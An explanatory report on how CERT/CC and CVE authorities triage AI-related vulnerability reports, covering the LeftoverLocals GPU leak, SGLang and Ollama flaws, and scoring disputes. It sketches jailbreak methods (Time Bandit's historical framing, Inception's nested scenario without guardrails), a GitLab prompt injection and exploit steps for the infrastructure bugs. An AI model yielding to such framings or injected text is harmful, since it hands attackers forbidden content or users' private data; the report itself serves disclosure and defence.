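# Triage of AI vulnerability reports by CSIRTs: software bugs in AI infrastructure and flaws in model behaviour

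## How vulnerability reports are coordinated, and the layers of an AI system

A computer security incident response team (CSIRT) handles security incidents for a group of users, such as a company, a university or, for a national CSIRT, a whole country. Many national CSIRTs also handle reports of security flaws in products. They pass each report privately to the company that makes the product (the vendor), allow time for a fix, and then tell the public. This practice is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), and a neutral body that runs it between finders and vendors is called a coordinator. One of the oldest coordinators is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors CERT/CC. According to CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD*, the center has coordinated disclosures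 since it opened in 1988.

Coordinators now receive reports about AI systems too. Some concern ordinary bugs in the hardware and software that run a model, such as a graphics chip that leaks memory or a server that lets strangers run code on it. Others concern what the model itself writes or does in response to certain inputs. Specialists disagree about where to draw the line between the two and how much it should matter. The answer affects which company has to act and whether the flaw gets a public identifier, so it helps to look first at how a coordinator handles a report that everyone agrees describes a vulnerability.

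### From report to publication

A finder who wants help from CERT/CC fills in a web form, which submits the report to *VINCE* (the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment), CERT/CC's platform where everyone involved in a case can talk to each other directly. Each submission gets a tracking number and stays "pending" while staff decide whether to take the case. According to CERT/CC's *Case Handling*, staff can ask the reporter questions during this time, and the reporter can add comments and files.

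In the next step, validation, staff try to confirm that the report is correct and rank it against the others in the queue. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists this job for both the coordinator and the vendor. Triage consists of validation and working out who must act. CERT/CC may decline to help even with a correct report, because the flaw is minor or because nobody has the time.

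If CERT/CC accepts the case, it contacts the vendor. There are often several vendors, because a flaw in a shared component also appears in products that other companies (the "downstream" vendors) have built on it. Vendors mark their status as affected, unaffected or unknown, and can add a statement, which CERT/CC copies word for word into its advisory. If a vendor doesn't reply, CERT/CC sends a reminder, tries to warn the downstream vendors, and publishes anyway.

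Coordinators set a publication date early, at least provisionally. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a default of 45 days from the initial report, whether or not a patch exists, though CERT/CC's walkthrough for reporters counts from the first attempt to contact the vendor. The wait is shorter if there is evidence that attackers already use the flaw, and longer if the fix requires a change to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. CERT/CC argues for publishing even without a fix because finders who see no responsible route to disclosure often feel they must go public themselves to force the vendor to act.

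The flaw normally gets a CVE ID before publication. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program keeps a public list of vulnerabilities, each with its own identifier, so that a vendor, a researcher and a hospital's IT department can be sure they mean the same flaw. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the IDs. Many are vendors; others are national CSIRTs, coordinators, open-source projects and firms that run bug bounties. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), each CNA works within a published scope, and the one whose scope fits best gets the first chance to assign. CERT/CC therefore leaves the ID to the vendor where it can. It assigns one itself when no affected vendor is a CNA, when a vendor CNA declines or cannot assign one, or when a case with many vendors is too complicated to wait.

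Once a flaw has a CVE ID, two more systems help describe it. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the non-profit MITRE, is a catalogue of types of weakness. A CVE ID identifies a particular flaw, while a CWE number identifies the kind of mistake behind it. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a vulnerability a severity score from 0 to 10, based on attributes such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network, how difficult the attack is, and how far it harms confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody alters data or systems without permission) and availability (the service keeps running). Speakers at a July forum of the CVE Program (2026) stressed that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists, not whether an organisation should fix it first.

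CERT/CC shares a draft advisory with the vendor and the reporter for comment one or two weeks before publication. It then publishes the final text as a vulnerability note, which has a number beginning with VU# and lists each vendor's status. The vendor and the finder usually publish their own advisories, and whoever assigned the CVE ID sends a record to the CVE list.

Coordinating reports takes staff time, and the number of reports is growing. The CVE list gained 48,171 entries in 2025, and the analyst Jerry Gamblin expected about 70,000 more in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Part of the extra work comes from AI tools that search for bugs. Participants in the July forum complained of duplicates, false positives and hallucinated findings, which someone has to read before rejecting. Deciding whether an odd chatbot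 answer is a vulnerability also takes coordinators' time away from other work.

### The layers of an AI system

To answer a question, a chatbot uses several products, often from different companies. Any of these products can have a flaw.

The bottom layer is the graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does the arithmetic, and the driver software that lets other programs use it. LeftoverLocals, a GPU memory leak that exposed chatbot answers to other programs on the same machine, is a vulnerability in this layer.

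The layer above the GPU is the machine-learning library, which developers use to build and run models. Hugging Face's Transformers is among the most widely used. Some models come with their own Python code, which could be malicious, so the library requires the user's consent before trusting it. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a bug, CVE-2026-80047, in versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. One function downloaded the code and saved it to disk before checking for consent. The library still did not run the code without permission, which limited the damage, but an attacker could place code on a machine without the owner's consent.

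The inference server, such as SGLang, vLLM or Ollama, loads a trained model and answers requests to it. SGLang has had flaws that let an attacker run code on the server. Many operators put a gateway such as LiteLLM in front of the server to route requests among different models. Attackers already target this layer. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists a LiteLLM flaw among the additions to CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities under active attack.

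The next layer is the application, or the agent if the model can act through tools such as a web browser or a database. The application gives the model instructions and often private data. Prompt injection does most of its harm at this layer. An attacker places text in the model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. In GitLab, a platform for software projects, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's tracker). The flaw's record in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, looks like that of any other bug. It lists the affected versions, credits the finder, and gives a CVSS score of 6.4, with high impact on confidentiality and integrity, and a weakness type of CWE-1427, which covers prompt injection.

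The last layer is the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. A jailbreak is an input that exploits what those numbers encode to get the model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes one such attack, "Time Bandit". The attacker set the conversation in the past, most successfully in the 1800s or 1900s, and then moved step by step towards forbidden topics. When CERT/CC tried it, ChatGPT removed the prompt for violating its usage policies and then answered it anyway. OpenAI mitigated the flaw, but the note does not describe what the company changed.

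### Two kinds of flaw

A practical way to sort these examples is to ask what would have to change to remove the problem.

A flaw in a particular piece of code or hardware is a conventional software bug. The Transformers case is a clear example, since the fix is to check for consent before saving the file. If the unwanted output or action arises from what the model has learned, with no defective line of code to correct, it is a model-behaviour flaw. The developer can retrain the model, filter its inputs and outputs, or restrict what it may do, and any of these may make the behaviour rarer without ruling it out. CERT/CC acknowledges in *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* that it is not always clear what "fixing" an AI vulnerability might mean. Model-behaviour flaws are also harder to prove. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) point out that a problem in a machine-learning model,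 unlike an ordinary software bug, has to meet a threshold of statistical validity.

GitLab's flaw shows why people argue about the line between software bugs and flaws in model behaviour. The model followed instructions in text it should have treated as data, which is learned behaviour. But GitLab released versions without the vulnerability, so it could stop the leak by changing its own product.

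NVIDIA, which makes GPUs and distributes models and an inference server, would assign such cases to the application. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* compares the model to a database under SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a query. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed the query along unchecked. On this view, a jailbroken model is also performing inference as designed. NVIDIA allows one narrow exception, for weights deliberately poisoned during training, because users can identify and replace a backdoored weight file. The argument is a good guide to where patches are possible, but it is less persuasive about who is at fault for a jailbreak, since developers design their models to refuse certain requests and a model that complies has not behaved as they intended.

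By contrast, MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, a category added to its catalogue in April 2026, notes that the catalogue defines most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether that behaviour comes from design, code, configuration or data. By that standard, a learned behaviour can be a weakness. The two camps agree more on the facts than on the theory, however. MITRE also observes that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities stem from common software weaknesses, and a working group on AI told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. The camps still disagree about the smaller share of reports for which no application-level repair would be enough.

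### Two definitions of "vulnerability"

Whether those remaining reports belong in the system at all depends partly on what the word "vulnerability" means. Two definitions matter most:

- In CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, it is a set of conditions or behaviours that lets somebody violate "an explicit or implicit security policy".
- In the CVE Program's rules, it is one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit, "causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability".

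The second definition was narrower for years. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, the CNA for a family of programming languages, still cites an older CVE wording that refers to a weakness in the "computational logic" of software and hardware and requires harm to one of the three properties. But the current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, add a second half after a semicolon that repeats CERT/CC's definition almost word for word. No "and" or "or" joins the two halves, so a reader can take the second as an alternative test or as a restatement of the first.

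In the "Inception" jailbreak, an attacker asks a model to imagine a fictional scenario, then a second scenario inside the first in which the model has no safety guardrails. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight affected services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and almost identical wording worked on all of them. The developers had a policy against giving out instructions for weapons or malware, and the model's behaviour let an attacker violate it. This meets CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability if a content rule counts as a security policy. CERT/CC published a note on the jailbreaks but rated them "of low severity on their own".

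The case looks weak under the test of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The attacker receives some text, but no private data leaks, no record changes and no service goes down. One could stretch "integrity" to cover a model's refusals, but most security staff don't use the word that way. DeepSeek replied to CERT/CC along these lines, calling the attack a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". CERT/CC's machine-readable copy of the note has no CVE IDs or CVSS score, although this does not prove that anyone requested an ID and was refused.

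Under today's rules, a CNA could no longer reject Inception on the definition alone, at least if it reads the second half as an alternative, but it would have other grounds. CNAs should not count as vulnerabilities behaviour with no security impact, or the ability to get past "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques", unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. A model's safety training fits that description fairly well, though the rules do not mention jailbreaks. However, a CNA may not refuse an ID solely because the technology is AI, and it should lean towards assigning one if it cannot reach a clear decision.

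A CNA can also exclude flaws in model behaviour through its scope. OpenAI (2025), which assigns CVE IDs for its own products, excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses from its CVE policy and directs reporters to separate channels for AI safety issues. CERT/CC can therefore accept a jailbreak as a vulnerability, coordinate it and publish a note on it, even if the vendor with the first right to assign it a CVE ID considers it out of scope.

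## A GPU memory leak that exposed chatbot answers

On 8 September 2023 the security firm Trail of Bits reported to CERT/CC that a program running on a GPU could read data left behind by another user's program. Tyler Sorensen, who found the flaw, had used it to reconstruct a chatbot's answers to another user. He and his colleagues named it LeftoverLocals. Its identifier is CVE-2023-4969, and CERT/CC's vulnerability note is VU#446598.

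Although the stolen data came from an AI system, the flaw was a conventional bug, and CERT/CC took it through the usual stages from intake to publication. Few AI cases are likely to fit the procedure better, but parts of the process were still messy.

### How the leak works

A GPU's processors are grouped into compute units. Every compute unit can use the card's large main memory ("global memory"), and each also has its own small, fast "local memory", where programmers temporarily store numbers that a calculation needs repeatedly. The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the graphics card in the researchers' main demonstration, has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, or about 5.5 MB in total.

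A program that runs on a GPU is called a kernel, which is different from an operating system kernel. Kernels are usually short, and a chatbot's software runs many in sequence, roughly one for each step of the arithmetic. GPUs generally finish one kernel before starting the next, even if the next is another user's. On the vulnerable GPUs, whatever the first kernel wrote to local memory is still there when the second one starts.

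For a long time, manufacturers had little reason to clear GPU memory. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) explains that they first built GPUs for graphics, where speed was critical and earlier security flaws had rarely had serious consequences. The specifications were often vague, and clearing memory can reduce performance somewhat. NVIDIA and Intel GPUs nevertheless appear to clear it. Mesa, an open-source driver for AMD cards, also does so, but it uses a separate kernel, and an attacker's kernel can run after the victim's and before the one that clears the memory.

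Exploiting the leak takes three steps:

1. The attacker runs a program on the same machine as the victim. It needs only ordinary permission to use the GPU, through a standard programming interface such as OpenCL, Vulkan or Apple's Metal.
2. The program launches a kernel that reserves as much local memory as it can and, without writing anything there first, copies the contents to global memory. This can take fewer than ten lines of code.
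3. The part of the program that runs on the main processor reads the copy, looks for anything useful, and starts again.

The victim has almost no way of noticing, because GPUs do not check or log reads of this kind.

### From leftover numbers to an answer

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) describes an attack on a user chatting with WizardLM, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The user runs the model with llama.cpp, a program for running language models on one's own hardware.

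Each GPU invocation leaked about 5.5 MB, the card's entire local memory, and each query to the model leaked about 181 MB, or roughly 33 invocations' worth (181 / 5.5 ≈ 33). This matches the model's 33 layers, each of which leaves 5.5 MB behind. A language model runs all its layers once for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so a "query" here is probably a single pass, and a long answer would leak far more.

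Even so, 5.5 MB is a small part of a layer's weights and inputs, which can total hundreds of megabytes. The attacker can't reconstruct the whole calculation from it, but doesn't need to. About half of the data leaked from each layer is model weights, which add up to about 80 MB over 33 layers. This is enough for the attacker to identify which public model the victim is using and download the same one.

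The attacker can reconstruct the chatbot's answer from the model's final layer. This layer multiplies a large matrix of weights, W, by a short list of numbers, h, which the earlier layers have computed from the conversation so far. The product Wh determines the next token. W takes up about 128 MB, too much to steal, but the attacker already has it in the downloaded copy of the model. The list h is only about 4 KB, and all of it sits in local memory because the GPU uses it repeatedly during the multiplication. The attacker copies h and computes Wh to obtain the token. Finding h was easy because it nearly always appeared as 4 KB of numbers with zeros on either side.

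Repeating this for every token recovers the model's responses with few errors. Some tokens appeared twice or were missing because the attacker's kernel ran at the wrong moment. Others were replaced by related words, such as "Facebook" in a text that mentioned Google and Amazon.

For the demonstration, Sorensen and Khlaaf replaced llama.cpp's routine for the final multiplication with a more typical one that keeps h in local memory. They write that a more complex attack would work against the original routine, but they did not build it. The method requires the victim to use a model that the attacker can download.

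The attacker must also share a machine with the victim, which limits the danger further. The researchers saw the leak on desktops and on Linux servers with several users, even between separate containers (packages that isolate one program from another). Large cloud providers are unlikely to let customers share a GPU in this way. On phones, the researchers could run two GPU apps at once only in very specific circumstances. A web page can't carry out the attack at present, because browsers initialise local memory before a page can read it. GCVE's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024) records that CISA and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) both scored the flaw 6.5 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability.

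### Four months of coordination

CERT/CC acknowledged the report on 11 September, began contacting vendors and set a provisional publication date of 11 December, allowing about twice its default of 45 days. It reserved the CVE ID on 14 September. AMD acknowledged the report the same day and Qualcomm the day after. NVIDIA replied on 29 September that the flaw did not affect its devices.

On 22 September the Khronos Group also received the report. Khronos doesn't make GPUs. It publishes the OpenCL and Vulkan specifications, which GPU makers implement, along with tests of whether they have done so correctly. Khronos put the researchers in touch with people at several affected vendors and discussed possible changes to the specifications and tests. (Sorensen had been an invited member of Khronos since 2019, which he disclosed, so he probably knew whom to ask.)

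The Vulkan specification was also useful evidence because it requires implementations to uphold any operating system guarantee that one process cannot see another's memory. A vendor whose GPU leaked memory through Vulkan could hardly argue that no rule forbade the leak.

Vendors asked for more time, and on 22 November Trail of Bits moved publication to 16 January 2024. *CVE-2023-4969 hw* (2023), the internal tracking entry at the Linux company Red Hat, dates from 4 December, so distributors were working on the problem before it became public.

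By then the group had grown to include software companies such as Google and Microsoft. Two days before publication, Google told the researchers that some GPUs from Imagination Technologies leaked, which Trail of Bits had not found when it tested an Imagination device. Imagination had already shipped a fix to its customers in December.

Apple was the hardest vendor to reach and did not reply until 13 January, despite Trail of Bits' repeated attempts to make contact through CERT/CC. The publication date did not change. According to CERT/CC's *GPU kernel implementations susceptible to memory leak*, the note went online at 16:59 UTC on 16 January, 130 days after the report, and the CVE record followed two minutes later.

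### Vendor responses

| Vendor | Trail of Bits' tests | Vendor's answer by publication | Status in CERT/CC's machine-readable note |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Leak | Confirmed, mitigations to follow | Affected |
| Apple | Leak | Fixes in M3 and A17 chips | Affected |
| Qualcomm | Leak | Firmware patch for some devices | Not listed |
| Imagination | No leak, though Google found one on other devices | Fixed in driver kit 23.3 | Affected |
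| Arm | Leftover data of disputed origin | Not affected | Not affected |
| NVIDIA | No leak | Not affected | Not affected |
| Intel | No leak | No reply to Trail of Bits | Not affected |
| Microsoft | None | "By design" | Not affected |
| Google | None on GPUs of its own | Mitigations in ChromeOS | Listed without a status |

The machine-readable note lists AMD, Apple, Imagination, Red Hat and the Android Open Source Project as affected, and Adobe, Arm, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Vivante Health as not affected. Vivante Health is a digestive-health company and may have been listed by mistake in place of Vivante, a GPU designer.

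Qualcomm's absence is the most puzzling. CERT/CC names Qualcomm in the text of the note as one of three makers whose GPUs fail to isolate memory, and Qualcomm had acknowledged the report within days. CERT/CC explains that its machine-readable format supports only "affected" and "not affected", so a vendor of unknown status gets neither. That probably explains why Google has neither, but Google still appears in the list of vendors and Qualcomm doesn't. CERT/CC gives no reason, and it may just be an omission. A company that relies on software to read these notes would not learn from this one that its Qualcomm devices might leak.

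Microsoft's status is doubtful for a different reason. It told CERT/CC that the behaviour was "by design" and closed its case, but CERT/CC recorded it as not affected. A vendor that calls a leak "by design" accepts that it happens and denies that it is a flaw, which is not the same as saying that its product doesn't leak. Microsoft didn't specify in its short statement which products it meant.

Red Hat and CERT/CC also disagree about whether Red Hat is affected. Red Hat's data, as GCVE reproduces them, list 198 of its products as not affected. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-4969* describes the problem as a flaw in AMD and refers users to AMD's drivers. Red Hat and CERT/CC may differ on whether a company that distributes software for a leaking GPU counts as affected.

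A more serious problem is that CERT/CC's entry in the CVE record gives the affected products as OpenCL 3.0.11 and Vulkan 1.3.224, both from Khronos, and names no GPU maker. But the Vulkan specification forbids the leak, and an IT department that checked its inventory for these two names could easily overlook the graphics cards. The NVD partly fixed the omission by adding AMD firmware and Imagination's driver kit, and INCIBE's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists products from all three companies. However, the NVD misfiled the flaw under CWE-401, which covers programs that fail to release memory they no longer need. The mistake presumably arose because programmers call that a "memory leak" too.

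### Why the usual procedure worked

Apart from Microsoft, the parties disputed who was affected, not whether LeftoverLocals was a vulnerability. The flaw crossed a boundary that everyone recognised, since operating systems have long been designed to keep one user's memory separate from another's. It therefore meets CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, which requires a violated security policy. It also meets the CVE Program's test of harm to confidentiality.

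Vendors could also check the claim themselves, using a pair of small programs that Trail of Bits wrote. The first fills local memory with a known value, such as 123, and the second looks for that value. If the second program reliably finds it, the GPU leaks. This test helped settle the dispute over Arm. On three devices with Arm GPUs, the second program found nonzero data but never the planted value. Arm said the data came from memory reuse within a single process, and the researchers had no evidence that it came from anywhere else.

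Each test result applied to a specific chip and driver, so vendors knew which products to examine. They also knew that a fix had to clear local memory after each kernel finished and before another ran. Application developers could in theory clear the memory themselves, but the relevant code is often deep inside libraries, and the compiler (which turns source code into machine instructions) may delete the clearing step because it appears to serve no purpose. Trail of Bits therefore argued for a fix at a lower level, such as the driver, which put the responsibility on the GPU makers rather than the developers of llama.cpp or WizardLM.

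The language model was mainly a way to show how much damage the bug could do. It behaved normally throughout, and retraining it would not have fixed the leak. Similar attacks could probably steal data from image processing or scientific computing. Researchers had found comparable leaks in NVIDIA GPUs years earlier, without looking at machine learning, and Trail of Bits suspects this is one reason why NVIDIA's cards passed the test.

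### Fixes since publication

Distributing the fixes took much longer than coordinating the disclosure. AMD first promised mitigations from March 2024, SC Media reported, and began releasing them in May. *GPU Memory Leaks*, AMD's security bulletin, describes a new operating mode that prevents processes from running on the GPU in parallel and clears its registers between them. An administrator has to turn the mode on, because it is off by default. AMD expects it to slow down machines on which several processes would otherwise share the GPU. A card with an up-to-date driver may therefore still leak data if nobody has turned the mode on.

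AMD released the drivers for some data-centre products in May 2024. Windows drivers for the RX 7000 series, which includes the card from the demonstration, arrived on 5 June 2025, nearly 17 months after publication. In May 2026 AMD's page still gave October 2025 as the target date for Windows drivers for its older RX 5000, RX 6000 and Vega cards. AMD may have released them without updating the page.

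Linux distributors had trouble working out where the fix would come from. Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024) assigned the flaw to a firmware package but noted that the security team was unsure whether AMD's fix would arrive there. In April 2026 the entry still marked that package as vulnerable in seven Ubuntu releases, with the fix deferred. Nobody had updated the entry since July 2024, so it is weak evidence of whether Ubuntu is still vulnerable.

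Qualcomm's progress is harder to follow. Its firmware update of 11 January 2024 fixed devices with the Snapdragon 845 chip, according to SC Media. The researchers had seen the leak on two Qualcomm phones, but these used other chips, the Snapdragon 835 and the Snapdragon 8 Gen 2. A spokesperson said that more patches were in progress, but it is unclear whether the 835 ever received one. In its security bulletins, Qualcomm tells users to ask their device's maker about patches. GCVE's *BDU:2024-00388*, a Russian-language entry on the flaw, links to the firmware update.

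When Trail of Bits repeated its tests on 10 January 2024, Apple's third-generation iPad Air no longer leaked, but a MacBook Air with an M2 chip still did. Apple's statement to CERT/CC mentions only the newer M3 and A17 chips, so it doesn't help owners of M2 machines.

CERT/CC last revised its note on 17 January 2024, the day after publication, and it lists none of AMD's later drivers. AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* covers a later leak of the same general kind, CVE-2024-36353, which let one process read what another had left in global memory on Linux. The flaw also scored 6.5, and this time the fix came with version 6.10 of the Linux kernel.

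## Bugs in machine-learning libraries and inference servers

A more routine AI case than LeftoverLocals involves a single open-source project and a bug with an obvious fix. The inference server SGLang has had many such bugs. Between March and July 2026, CERT/CC published five notes on it, covering 14 CVE IDs, all without a reply from the maintainers before publication.

### A model file that runs code

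CERT/CC published VU#915947 on 20 April 2026 about CVE-2026-5760, a flaw that Stuart Beck reported in how SGLang handles chat templates. Developers train a chat model on conversations in a fixed pattern, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. A chat template tells the server how to arrange new messages in the same pattern. A model file in the common GGUF format can carry the template as a metadata field alongside the weights.

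Developers write these templates in Jinja2, a small language for filling in text. An unrestricted Jinja2 template can reach Python's own functions, including some that run commands on the computer, so Jinja2 also offers a sandboxed mode for templates from untrusted sources. SGLang did not use this mode in one place. As CERT/CC describes the attack, it has four steps:

1. The attacker makes a GGUF file whose chat template contains hidden code and a phrase that activates the vulnerable part of SGLang.
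2. The victim downloads the file and loads it into SGLang.
3. Somebody sends a request to the reranking endpoint, the address at which SGLang sorts documents by their relevance to a query.
4. SGLang renders the template without a sandbox, and the attacker's code runs on the server with SGLang's permissions.

The attacker can then steal data, stop the service or move on to other machines on the network.

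CERT/CC recommended that SGLang switch to Jinja2's sandboxed environment. When it last revised its vulnerability note, on 27 April, it had received no reply and no patch. The project merged the recommended change two days later, and CERT/CC added a link to it in the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026) the same day. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*, an AI-written entry in the security company's database, gives 0.5.11 as the first fixed version. Someone who reads only the vulnerability note, though, would think the bug is still open.

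### Why the server is at fault

This flaw has to be fixed in SGLang's source code, and the CVE record accordingly classifies it as CWE-94, code injection. Whoever triages the report could mistake it for a flaw in the model, because the harmful file is a model that the victim may well have downloaded from a repository such as Hugging Face. But the attack doesn't depend on the weights. The code in the template runs while the server is preparing the model's input, before the model has computed anything, and an attacker could attach the same template to good weights. Retraining the model would therefore not help, and if Hugging Face deleted the file, the attacker could upload another.

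Most people would expect a GGUF file to contain data, not code, so executing part of one without warning is a fault in the server. The operator who chose to load a stranger's file still bears some of the blame, as with any program downloaded from the internet.

A later SGLang flaw, CVE-2026-15976, is a harder case because the malicious code can be in the weights file. Some model files store weights in pickle, a Python format that saves objects along with instructions for rebuilding them. Python follows these instructions when it loads the file, so an attacker can include instructions that run any command. When SGLang fetches new weights from a Hugging Face repository, it can fall back to loading pickle files with a protective setting switched off.

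This is still a conventional software bug. The code runs when SGLang reads the file, regardless of what the model has learned, and a stricter loader would reject the file. The poisoned weights for which NVIDIA would allow a CVE ID are different because the attacker has changed how the model behaves.

### Similar bugs and their scores

Chat templates had already caused trouble in other projects. The Hacker News puts SGLang's flaw in the same class as CVE-2024-34359, or "Llama Drama", in llama-cpp-python, a package for running models from Python programs. It adds that the inference server vLLM addressed the same attack surface in late 2025, under CVE-2025-61620. Llama-cpp-python and vLLM have both patched their flaws. The severity scores are 9.8 for SGLang, 9.7 for llama-cpp-python and 6.5 for vLLM.

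The Hacker News does not explain the gap in scores. The vLLM flaw probably scored lower because a malicious template could exhaust the server's memory or processing time, but not run code. A bug that gave strangers full control of a server over the network could hardly score as low as 6.5. All three flaws arise because the server trusts a template it should not, but a coordinator can't infer the severity of one from another.

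SGLang's score of 9.8 is also open to question. CISA scored the attack as requiring no user interaction, although somebody has to download the attacker's file and load it. If CISA had counted that as interaction, the score would be 8.8, which is "high" instead of "critical". CISA may have assumed that operators of an inference server load models routinely. A CSIRT that works through its queue in order of score should be aware of this uncertainty.

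### The rest of the SGLang series

Most of SGLang's other serious flaws come from pickle. An SGLang server runs as several processes that send each other messages, and in various places SGLang unpacked these messages with pickle without checking who had sent them. An attacker who could reach the right port could run code by sending a single message. Orca Security, which reported the first batch of these flaws, counted more than 20 such pickle calls in the codebase.

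| CERT/CC note | Type of bug | Preconditions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| VU#665416, 12 March | Three pickle flaws | Two need an optional feature and a reachable port; one needs a victim to open a malicious crash file | 0.5.10, after publication |
| VU#915947, 20 April | Code execution through a chat template | Victim loads a malicious model; a request reaches the reranking endpoint | 0.5.11, after publication |
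| VU#777338, 18 May | Two code-execution flaws, one arbitrary file write | Optional feature enabled; network access | None at publication; none recorded later for CVE-2026-7301 |
| VU#326070, 16 July | Code execution through pickle | Expert-parallel backup enabled; network access | None at publication |
| VU#281278, 30 July | Six flaws, three with code execution | Vary; most need no login | None at publication |

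CERT/CC may have given the wrong precondition for one of the three flaws in its May note. According to CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), all three require multimodal generation, the mode that produces images and video. Antiproof, which found the flaws, agrees about CVE-2026-7301, a pickle flaw, and CVE-2026-7302, which lets an attacker write files anywhere the server can by putting "../" in the name of an upload. But it says CVE-2026-7304 instead requires an option that lets users supply their own code for adjusting the model's word choices. This option is off by default, though SGLang's documentation recommends it for serving DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4. If Antiproof is right, an operator who serves only text could read CERT/CC's note and wrongly conclude that none of the flaws applies.

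Later database entries show no fix for CVE-2026-7301. In late June, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-536* (2026), an entry in an open database of flaws in open-source software, listed versions 0.5.5 to 0.5.12 as affected. The security company Snyk lists every version from 0.5.5 onwards as affected and none as fixed. Such databases can lag behind a project's own code, so this is good but not conclusive evidence that the flaw remains.

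The first July note covers CVE-2026-14890, a flaw in SGLang's backup system for models split across many processors. The system accepted pickled messages from the network without requiring a password. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) records no reply from the maintainers but reports that they have begun replacing pickle with msgpack, a format that carries only data. Operators could already turn pickle off with the SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC setting, which was on by default.

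Apoorv Dayal reported the six flaws in the last note, which have less in common:

- CVE-2026-15969 gets malicious code past a filter called SafeUnpickler, through an endpoint that loads add-on weights.
- CVE-2026-15971 allows code execution if the operator has turned on an optional "dumper" subsystem.
- CVE-2026-15974 lets an attacker supply an "image" address that makes the server fetch local files or contact internal services.
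- CVE-2026-15976 is the unsafe loading of weights described above.
- CVE-2026-15977 reveals API keys and details of the server's encryption key file if the operator has set only an administrator's key.
- CVE-2026-15978 lets an attacker copy all the model's weights if the operator has set no keys at all.

CERT/CC described its attempts at coordination as unsuccessful. Wiz lists five of the six as unfixed and omits CVE-2026-15969.

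SGLang's developers had foreseen the problem with SafeUnpickler four months before Dayal's report confirmed it. In March, the contributor zwang86 (2026) proposed the filter in *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989* as a quick repair for all three flaws in the first note. A reviewer objected that attackers would always find a way around a list of forbidden functions. The developers agreed to keep the filter for a script that replays crash files and to find something better for the network messages.

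### A memory leak in Ollama

Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, had a different type of bug. CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (VU#518910, 2026) describes CVE-2026-5757, which Jeremy Brown found with AI's help.

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision, so the model uses less memory and runs faster. A GGUF file includes a count of the numbers in each block of weights, and Ollama used that count without checking it against the actual data. If the count was far too high, Ollama read past the end of the data into whatever was next in its memory. The programming language Go normally prevents this, but Ollama used a function that bypasses the protection. Ollama then saved the stray data as part of a new model, and the attacker could tell it to upload that model to a server they chose.

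An attacker needs access to the upload interface and the ability to start quantization. CERT/CC notified Ollama on 9 February 2026, could not reach anyone there, and published the vulnerability on 22 April with no patch available.

Ten days later the security firm Cyera described a very similar bug, CVE-2026-7482. The firm's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) shows how three requests to an Ollama server can extract users' messages, system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and environment variables, which often include passwords for other services. Cyera estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers are reachable from the internet.

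These are very probably the same flaw. Both accounts describe an oversized count in a GGUF file, an unchecked read during quantization, the same bypass of Go's protection, and the same upload route for the stolen data. OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) lists every version before 0.17.1 as vulnerable, which includes 0.13.5, the version in CERT/CC's CVE record.

CERT/CC says an attacker can also write to memory, while Cyera describes only reading it. The CVE Program's *There exists an unauthenticated remote information disclosure vulnerability* (2026) adds two weakness types to Brown's flaw and includes a CISA score of 7.5, compared with Cyera's 9.1. NewMaxx's *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (2026) noted in May that neither Ollama nor the finders had clarified whether the two flaws were the same, so the question is formally open.

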